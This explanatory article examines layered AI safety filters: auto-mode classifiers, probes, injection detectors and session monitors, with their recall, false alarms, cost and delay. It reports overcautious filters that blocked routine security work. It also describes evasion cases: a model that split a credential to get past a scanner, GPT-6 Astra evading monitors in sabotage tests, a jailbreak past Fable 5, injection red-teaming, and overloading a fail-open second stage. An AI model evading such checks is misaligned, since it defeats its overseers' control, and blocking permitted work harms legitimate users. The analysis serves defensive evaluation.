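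Retries make the false alarms tolerable. Suppose an agent sends 500 harmless actions to the classifier in a long session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is 87%. If each block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. With retries, a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt, and an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 false blocks.

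The same mechanism gives a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent made three attempts at the same harmful goal, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Repeated attempts probably resemble each other, which would lower that figure, but an agent that learned from each refusal could raise it. The risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to bring in the user after only three blocks in a row.

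### Does auto mode catch more than people do?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic published several tests to support the change.

For the largest study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

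| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would therefore have raised recall only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

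This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more than people who click through requests out of habit. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends human review for risky changes to live systems. The published results don't include how many harmless commands auto mode blocked during the study.

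Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, ran the next test during a two-week pilot with Anthropic, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had not received. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who paid for the pilot.

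Across all the attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. On those attacks, the stronger version caught about half of what the classifier had previously missed, but missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Anthropic reported no false-positive rate for the stronger version, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more overall.

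Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections. The company prepared 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

However, even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models. If that average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, two attacks succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks adapted to the newer models might succeed more often. Later that month, an outside researcher reported a successful injection.

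### A sandbox in place of the first check

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, reaches a similar result with one reviewer model. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change only certain files and can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex tries to do something outside the sandbox, a separate model decides whether to allow the action, a process OpenAI calls Auto-review.

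*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The sandbox reduces the reviewer's work about as much as a first-stage model would. It limits the damage any action can do, so it doesn't depend on predicting which actions are dangerous. But the reviewer never examines harm inside the sandbox, such as a destructive edit to a file the agent is free to change.

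On OpenAI's own synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in real sessions.

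Auto mode's 83% recall was measured on real overeager actions instead of synthetic ones, so these figures don't show that Auto-review is better. In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published those results.

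### Checking the text that agents read

Auto mode's classifier stops a hijacked agent from acting, while the probe that scans incoming text is meant to prevent the hijacking. If the probe flags text as a likely injection, Claude Code adds a warning and still passes the text to the agent. A false alarm makes the agent more cautious but doesn't withhold the text, so more false alarms are acceptable from the probe than from a filter that blocks text.

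At a false-positive rate of 1%, the recall of detectors that block text varies widely between benchmarks. In Liu's comparison, the Horizon-Labs classifier's recall on one benchmark was less than half its recall on another.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages. Its benchmark, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, consists mostly of injections that a working browser agent encountered on real websites. Each page with an injection has an otherwise identical copy without it, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing the topics or styles of suspicious pages.

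The researchers also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters. The training penalized it for misclassifying a page and for failing to score an attacked page well above its clean copy. The table compares it with general-purpose models that received only a written prompt. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate.

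| Detector, reading a page's HTML code | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

The small detector has the best balance and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. But it has an advantage here because it was trained on other pages from the same benchmark. Its false-positive rate was higher on other versions of the same pages, reaching 7.4% when the pages were in Markdown, a simple text format.

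Even a 1.4% false-positive rate is high for an agent that reads many pages. If the errors were independent, an agent that read 50 clean pages would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms, because most of the benchmark's clean pages come from pages that a detector had flagged as suspicious or that contained suspicious phrases.

A second stage could help, but its recall matters as much as its false-positive rate. If Opus 5.5 had to confirm each flag, the cascade could catch at most about 80% of the attacks. With Astra as the second model, recall would be between 94% and 97%, however much the two models' mistakes overlapped. That cascade's false-positive rate would be at most 1.4%, and lower if Astra cleared some of the small detector's false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test either cascade.

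Their data collection shows how many false alarms a live detector can produce. Over about a year, the browser agent's classifier flagged around 603,000 pages. The researchers added other pages with suspicious phrases, removed duplicates and had three large models vote on the rest. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, at most about 11% of its flags would have been real injections according to the vote.

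NotInject, a test from the developers of the PIGuard classifier, measures how often detectors flag harmless text that contains words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The developers designed PIGuard to reduce these false positives, but PIGuard was the classifier that flagged "Password updated." in Liu's comparison. A test based on such words therefore covers only some of the harmless text that detectors can flag.

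Checking text separately from the agent's main task can catch injections that the same model misses while doing the task. Chen and colleagues also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it recognized the injection when asked only to look for one.

Some detectors combine a fast local check with a slower remote one. Lan and Kaul describe one for browser agents in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026). A small model runs on the user's device, a larger one runs in the cloud, and fixed rules restrict what the agent may do. In their tests, local checks alone missed 86.9% of attacks that depended on the meaning of the text, while the full system let fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

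Those numbers would be hard to achieve if the cloud model checked only what the local model flagged, because most of the attacks would never reach the cloud model. The improvement must come mostly from the cloud model and the fixed rules acting on text the local model had passed. The system therefore works more like a filter that blocks text when any stage flags it than like a cascade in which later stages clear false alarms.

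### Checking whole sessions

Some harmful behavior is visible only across many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never found the whole credential and each step could look acceptable by itself.

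OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the session as a whole. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. When OpenAI recreated the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data for businesses, monitors AI agents in two stages. A small model screens the record of everything an agent did, and a reasoning model examines the suspicious records with added context, including the user's role and permissions. The context matters because an attack on a company's network and an authorized security test can involve the same commands.

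The company's own figures show how often that happens. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as dangerous | 21 |
| Possibly dangerous | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed detections. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were dangerous, precision would be 8%. Snowflake warns that these figures don't represent the detector's accuracy in production. They also can't measure its recall, because the review included only sessions the detector had flagged.

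In another internal trial, the detector examined about 6,000 sessions from the company's security testers. It initially found risky activity by all of them but raised no alerts after taking their permissions into account. In a trial on about 12,000 records from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One was correctly flagged because an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a shared workspace. The other two were doing normal development work that resembled a search for targets on a network.

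Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal records a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36, which is few enough for a security team to investigate. To look for missed cases during its trials, the company had three reasoning models review every record and sent the records they disagreed on to human reviewers. This process would have missed any dangerous session that all three models classified as harmless, and Snowflake hasn't published a recall figure.

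OpenAI's larger monitoring system has more than two stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded the system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Activation classifiers run on every token a model produces. They send possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case is escalated. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

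If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Treating unresolved cases as dangerous protects against missed attacks, but a false alarm that is hard to rule out can interrupt an expensive training run.

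OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers. The company first required it for training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It later extended the monitoring to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, including use by outside customers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). These announcements don't include recall or false-positive rates for the system. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks when researchers told it to try.

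## When is a second model worth its time and cost?

A filter that adds 20% to the computation, as OpenAI's agent monitoring does, would be expensive for a public chatbot. With two models, the bill depends on how much each costs and how often the second one runs. If the first-stage model costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average is

cost per request = c₁ + e·c₂

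The costs can be in dollars, arithmetic operations or seconds of processor time, as long as both use the same unit.

In Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues put the first classifier's cost at about a third of the second's and the escalation rate at about 10%. If c₂ is 1, the total cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. Its share is larger, even though it is the cheaper model, because it runs about ten times as often.

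By this formula, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. The published totals imply a factor of only 1.8, because the new system cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier it replaced, and the newer second-stage classifier would have cut them by a factor of 3 on its own. The "one third" may be a rough figure, or the escalated exchanges may be longer than average. By either estimate, upgrading the classifier saved more than adding a stage in front of it.

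### The break-even point

A cascade is cheaper than the second model alone if c₁ + e·c₂ is less than c₂, which means

c₁ < (1 − e)·c₂

The table gives the cascade's cost as a percentage of the cost of running the second model on every request.

| Cost of the first model relative to the second | 1% escalated | 5% escalated | 10% escalated | 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
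| 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| 33% | 34% | 38% | 43% | 83% |
| 60% | 61% | 65% | 70% | 110% |

Most cascades pass this test easily, though the answer can depend on the unit: GuardChain saved money but not time.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses the same formula and reports one case on each side of the break-even point. CTO is a 4-billion-parameter cybersecurity model from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that ran these tests on its own product. The model's fast mode reads a text and returns a probability without writing anything, while its slow mode writes out a verdict.

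When CTO reviewed records of agents' behavior for signs of risk, the fast mode took 81 milliseconds per record and the slow mode 568. The cascade used the slow mode on 9.3% of the records. The formula predicts an average of 134 milliseconds, and the measured average was 133.

For questions about malware reports, the fast mode first picked out the relevant evidence in 456 milliseconds, and then every report went to the slow mode. The two steps together took 1,372 milliseconds, nearly twice the 750 that the slow mode took to give a complete answer alone. A first stage can save time only if it settles some cases by itself.

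### Why a probe changes the calculation

When the first model costs a third as much as the second, the cascade costs at least a third as much as running the second model on every request, however few requests it escalates. Cutting Anthropic's escalation rate from 10% to 5% would have reduced the total cost by only about 12%.

A linear probe takes almost no compute, so the formula reduces to e·c₂, and halving the escalation rate halves the total compute. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of live traffic, which gives a total of 0.055, or 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold saving.

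The share of requests escalated to the second model is nearly the same as the first model's false-positive rate, because almost all traffic is harmless. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) therefore counts only harmless requests when calculating the cost of a cascade. Each extra percentage point in the first model's false-positive rate adds 1% of the cost of running the second model on all traffic.

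### Paying once to read the text

Before an LLM generates any output, it computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt. A server can keep those values in a prompt cache. If a later call to the same model begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them and processes only the text that follows.

This helps a cascade whose two stages run on one model. Let r be the cost of reading the text and w the cost of writing a reasoned verdict. A fast check costs about r, and a slow check by itself costs r + w. The cascade then costs

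without a cache: r + e(r + w)

with a shared cache: r + e·w

Suppose reading the input accounts for 80% of the cost of a slow check, as it might for a long agent session with a short verdict, and the fast check escalates 34% of cases. Without a cache, the cascade costs 0.8 + 0.34 = 1.14 times as much as running the slow check every time. If the two checks share a cache, the slow check doesn't have to read the input again, and the cascade costs 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87 times as much. A shared cache keeps the cascade cheaper than the slow check alone as long as the fast check settles some of the cases.

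CTO's two modes share a cache in this way. The two checks in Claude Code's auto mode are also suited to sharing a cache, since they read the same session and differ only in the instruction at the end. The shared text has to come first because the second call can't reuse any cached text after the first difference.

Different models can't share cached work, so an operator who wants the savings from caching has to give up a second model with different weaknesses. Probes partly avoid this conflict because they reuse the chatbot's computation instead of the second classifier's. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried an intermediate design. They copied the chatbot's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. It detected dangerous prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much computation as the chatbot. They report 4.25% for the retrained layer, but call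 that figure illustrative because the real one would reveal details of the chatbot's design.

### The average wait and the long waits

The same formula gives the average delay, with d₁ and d₂ for the time each model takes:

average delay = d₁ + e·d₂

The average delay can be low while many users still wait a long time. Suppose the first model takes 50 milliseconds and the second always takes 1.5 seconds. At an escalation rate of 4%, the average delay is 110 milliseconds, and at 6% it is 140. But engineers often judge a service by its 95th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. That figure rises from 50 milliseconds at the 4% rate to 1.55 seconds at the 6% rate, because the slowest 5% of requests have then all gone through both models.

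In practice the second model's delay varies. If the escalation rate is above 5%, the 95th-percentile delay is d₁ plus the second model's delay at the percentile

1 − 0.05/e

At an escalation rate of 10%, the 95th-percentile added delay across all requests equals the second model's median delay, because the slower half of the escalated requests make up the slowest 5% of the total. At 5.5%, the rate of Anthropic's probe, it equals only the 9th percentile of the second model's delay, which is a fairly quick response for that model.

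Published measurements show how much the two kinds of model differ in speed. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reported delays of 45 to 57 milliseconds for a family of open classifiers with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, based on the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives delays for LLM judges that check whether an agent's actions match its user's request. The page is undated, but the models are from 2025.

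| Check | Typical delay | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| CTO, probability only, jailbreak requests (October 2026) | 8 ms | – |
| CTO, probability only, detecting refusals | 47 ms | – |
| CTO, written verdict on the same refusals | 254 ms | – |
| SingGuard-NSFA, classification mode (July 2026) | 45–57 ms | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano as judge | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| GPT-5 as judge | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
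| GPT-5 nano as judge | 5.9 s | 10.1 s |

The rows come from different hardware and texts of different lengths, so only the large gaps are meaningful. A smaller judge is not always faster. GPT-5 nano took longer than the much larger GPT-5, probably because it wrote more reasoning before it answered. Even when a smaller judge is faster, the time saved may not justify the bad actions it misses. GPT-4.1 nano was about a third of a second faster than GPT-4.1 mini, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught none of the bad actions in OpenAI's test, while mini caught 98.6%.

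For agents, the total delay over a task matters more than the delay of any one check. OpenAI's tool checks each action before it runs and each result after it returns, so an agent that makes 20 tool calls goes through 40 checks. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, these add about a minute. A 50-millisecond first stage that escalated 8% of the checks to the judge would reduce the delay to about seven seconds.

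### What a check can still prevent

An operator can also keep the check from delaying the chatbot by running it while the chatbot works or after it has finished, but the later the check ends, the less it can stop.

| When the check runs | What the user waits for | What a flag can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers or acts | The whole check | The entire answer or action |
| In parallel, with the answer held back | Only the time by which the check outlasts the model | The entire answer |
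| During the answer | Nothing, or a pause | The rest of the answer |
| Afterwards | Nothing | Later attacks by the same user or with the same method |

Actions usually need a check before they run. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to send $1,000 to a stranger. A flag raised after the transfer can only help someone try to recover the money. Checking the tool's result is too late to stop the action, but it can keep private data out of the answer, as in OpenAI's second example, where a weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature.

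Checking in parallel works well for a chatbot's prompts. If the check takes 1.5 seconds and the chatbot needs 0.8 seconds to produce its first word, holding that word until the check finishes makes the user wait an extra 0.7 seconds instead of 1.5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that small classifiers can finish before the first word is ready and so add no delay. When the check blocks a prompt, the operator pays for the start of an answer that nobody will see, but this is rare when attacks are rare. A prompt check can't detect danger that becomes visible only in the answer.

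Checks during the answer cover that case. A probe has an advantage here because its score is ready as soon as the chatbot has computed each token, while a separate classifier must first process the new text and so always lags a little. How much a late stop matters depends on the content. Half of a long laboratory protocol may be of little use, but a single line is enough to leak a password.

A check that runs after the answer is sent can use a slow reasoning model and look at many conversations together. It can lead to a banned account or supply examples for retraining the first stage, but the attacker will already have the answer.

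### When flagged traffic surges

Operators size the second stage for the share of traffic that normally reaches it, which makes it easy to overload. The invented service with a million requests a day receives about 11.6 per second. At an escalation rate of 5%, the second stage gets about 0.58 per second. Suppose it can handle one per second. A standard formula for queues, which assumes random arrivals and varying lengths, gives the average time from arrival to verdict as

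s / (1 − u)

where s is the time the model needs for one request and u is the share of its capacity in use. With s at one second, the average is 2.4 seconds at normal load. If the escalation rate rises to 8%, it becomes 13.5 seconds. At 9%, requests arrive faster than the model can handle them, and the queue grows until the surge ends. Large services spread the work over many machines and cope better with high loads, but they too fall behind once demand exceeds capacity.

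This can happen with almost no change in total traffic. A news story about a virus could fill a biology filter with harmless questions. On a service that handles more than 40,000 requests an hour, an attacker could cause it deliberately by sending about 1,500 extra requests in an hour, all written to trip the first stage.

The operator then has to choose what happens to waiting requests. Rapidflare, which supplies AI agents to other companies, describes a safety check that lets a query through if the check fails or times out. This is reasonable for a product assistant whose filter mostly keeps conversations on topic. On a filter for weapons requests, the same rule would let an attacker get past the second stage by overloading it.

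Blocking every request that the second model can't review also works poorly, since Anthropic's filter would then refuse about 110 times as many requests. A better fallback is to block only requests that the first model scores above a much higher threshold until the queue clears, although this misses some attacks. An agent can instead ask its user for approval. Limiting how many escalations one account can cause makes it harder to overload the second model deliberately.

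### The case for one model

All of this complexity would be unnecessary if one good model could check everything. Mayoral-Vilches tested that option on 2,000 jailbreak requests and 210 harmless requests written in a similar style:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Slow mode on every request | 96.6% | 14.3% |
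| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The slow mode alone caught 43 more attacks than the cascade and raised one fewer false alarm. The cascade's only advantage was lower cost, because it ran the slow mode on only about 34% of requests. That percentage comes from a test where nine in ten requests were attacks, so it does not predict the cost on ordinary traffic.

The result is weaker evidence against cascades than it looks. This cascade sent inputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to the slow mode but, strangely, blocked those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 without further review. About 20 of its 31 false alarms were in that lower range, so the slow mode could not clear them.

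The slow mode helped little, even on the requests it checked. In this design, it could only clear requests that the fast mode would have blocked at a threshold of 0.2. Compared with using the fast mode alone at that threshold, it cleared three false alarms but also let through about 22 real attacks. Both modes use the same model weights, and their mistakes may overlap too much for one to correct the other.

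Another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests supports the careful model more strongly. It used AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, with CTO as the agent and one of its modes as the guard. The figures for legitimate tasks are from runs without an attack.

| Guard | Successful attacks (of 64) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| Fast mode | 4 | 13 |
| Slow mode | 2 | 22 |

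The slow guard stopped most attacks, and the agent completed only one fewer task with it than with no guard. With the fast guard, the agent completed ten fewer. A cascade might have recovered some of those ten, but the paper does not test one here. The samples are small, so the difference between two and four successful attacks means little.

The cheaper model is sometimes the more accurate one. When CTO was used to detect refusals, its fast mode was right 96.5% of the time. The slow mode missed about half of the refusals, and sending it the uncertain cases reduced accuracy to 82.3%. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that combining the modes is worthwhile when they fail on different cases, and that otherwise the better one should be used alone.

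*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) argues for general models over specialized filters. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, tested products such as Meta's Prompt Guard and LLM Guard in January and February 2025. It compared them with general LLMs asked in one line to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised by jailbreaks. Half of the score depends on recall, split equally between plain and disguised harmful prompts, and half depends on false positives on plain harmless prompts.

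The general models scored higher than every specialized product. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded prompts in some categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard also caught none of the prompts written in base64, a simple text encoding. Some products flagged a harmless request for a hot chocolate recipe when it came inside a jailbreak template.

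The comparison is somewhat unfair to products like Prompt Guard, whose makers designed them to detect attack techniques rather than dangerous subjects. CeSIA replies that a real filter has to handle both. The score also leaves out false alarms on harmless prompts in jailbreak form, where a general model might do badly. The tests covered only a few products, and both the products and the general models are now more than a year old.

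The zero scores matter most for a cascade because the second stage can't make up for them. So the BELLS results are a good reason to avoid narrow filters as a first stage, but not necessarily to avoid cascades.

One reader of CeSIA's post objected to the cost of using a general model for everything. A chatbot that monitors its own traffic roughly doubles the computation. CeSIA answers that critical applications should put robustness first. However, a judge as expensive as the chatbot would add only about 5.5% to the bill if it ran as often as Anthropic's probe escalates traffic.

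### How much accuracy the cheap stage gives up

The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggests that the loss can be very small. They built cascades to detect prompts asking for help with biological weapons. They varied the first stage and always used a classifier as large as the chatbot for the second. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack an earlier Anthropic system.

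A cascade with a probe or the retrained layer as its first stage cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss in performance. Based on the cost figures, the retrained layer could escalate at most about 5.7% of harmless prompts and stay under that tenth. The probe, which costs about 0.1% as much as the chatbot, could escalate nearly 10%. When the total budget was under 5% of the large classifier's cost, the probe was the best first stage.

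Some of the cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two models made different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the first stage cleared many requests that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have correctly flagged.

The study's weak point is that its attack prompts came from people who were trying to beat a different system and didn't know about the probes. Anthropic's later red-teaming of its production filter partly addresses this, since paid attackers worked against a cascade that included a probe, but that test did not compare the cascade with running the larger classifier on everything.

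The difference between the two results fits the cost formula. CTO's slow mode is a small model that writes a few words, so there was little to save, and its two modes share weights. Anthropic's second stage was very expensive, and its two stages processed the evidence differently.

An operator can put a price on the remaining loss. If running the second model on everything would raise recall by ΔR over the cascade, with the same false-positive rate, and b is the base rate, then

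cost per extra attack caught = ((1 − e)·c₂ − c₁) / (b·ΔR)

Suppose the million-request service, with its 100 attacks a day, uses a nearly free first stage that escalates 8% of requests to a judge costing a tenth of a cent per call. Running the judge on every request instead would cost an extra $920 a day. With the 2.2-point difference in recall from the CTO test, it would catch about two more attacks a day, at roughly $420 each. That is well worth the money if the attacks are attempts to make a biological weapon, but hard to justify if they only get a shopping assistant to write poems. Every user would also have to wait for the judge, instead of about one in twelve.

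## How should the two thresholds be set?

An operator that pays $420 to catch one more attack has in effect decided that a missed attack costs at least that much. The right setting for both thresholds depends on how much the operator thinks a missed attack and a false alarm each cost. Once it has put a dollar figure on each, it can look for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost.

### What a missed attack costs

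Anthropic gave very high priority to avoiding misses in biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that only selected organizations can use. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but refining the filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

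A miss can also have serious consequences when it does almost no direct harm. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports her view that the prompts were designed to support defensive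 work. If she is right, the bypass did almost no direct harm, but the miss still left Anthropic without its new model for nearly three weeks.

Nobody can put that kind of reaction into a formula in advance, but the harm is easier to grade. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could find it. An operator could use these scores to sort misses into a few classes, then decide how much weight to give each class.

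### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the filter does after a flag.

| Response to a flag | What a harmless user loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The answer | Anthropic's chat filter |
| Pause for a second check | A short wait | OpenAI's activation classifiers |
| Warn the agent | Very little | Claude Code's injection probe |
| Block one action and allow a retry | An extra attempt | Claude Code's auto mode |
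| Use a less capable model | Some quality | Claude Fable 5 |
| Ask a person | Somebody's time and attention | Auto mode after repeated blocks |
| Review the conversation later | Some privacy | Claude's self-assessment |
| Restrict the account | Many later answers | OpenAI's account enforcement |

In self-assessment, Claude rates each conversation for signs of harm just after it answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the company's figures for Fable 5: a false-positive rate of 1%, and flags on 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had found. That rate is tolerable here because a false alarm only makes the review queue longer. (The 78% is not quite recall, because it leaves out any attacks that the expensive classifier missed.)

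With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI responded to cybersecurity flags by moving users whose activity looked suspicious to a less capable model. According to its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company no longer does this and now blocks individual high-risk messages in some settings. If it blocks a message by mistake, the user loses one answer.

OpenAI filters more strictly for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. It blocks their high-risk messages unless the user has joined its programme for verified security professionals. For other customers, it monitors use and acts against malicious accounts afterwards. The filter is presumably stricter because later review is hard without stored conversations.

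Acting against an account can do much more damage than blocking a message, especially when the account belongs to a company with thousands of users. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so it can restrict one person without cutting off the whole application.

### The complaints about Fable 5

When Fable 5's filters block a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. That is better than a refusal, but security researchers still complained. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), a TechCrunch report, quotes one who said that "even asking for a code review" set off the filter. In an open letter covered by CyberScoop, researchers called the guardrails oversensitive compared with those of other leading models.

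Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some harmless requests would be blocked at first. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only just gets past the filter usually reaches something harmless.

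After the suspension, Anthropic made the filter even stricter by training a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag routine coding and debugging more often. Luta Security objected that defenders do such work every day. It also suggested that a refusal can leak information by revealing which subjects the filter treats as dangerous.

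Some users switch to another model when a filter blocks their work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. He finished with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. This is only one case, and the developer did not say which Claude model he had used. But it shows a drawback of blocking that an operator can easily overlook, because the operator can't monitor the work after the user leaves.

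All of this is evidence that the false alarms were real and annoying, but it doesn't show how often they happened. The people complaining do the kind of work that a cyber filter is most likely to flag, so their experience is weak evidence about the average user's.

Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, disagreed with critics in the field and told TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the guardrails later. In August, Anthropic relaxed its biology filter by rewriting the rules behind the classifier and retraining it. In the company's own tests, this reduced the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it has not published a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better classification and how much from flagging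 fewer requests of every kind.

### Different thresholds for verified defenders

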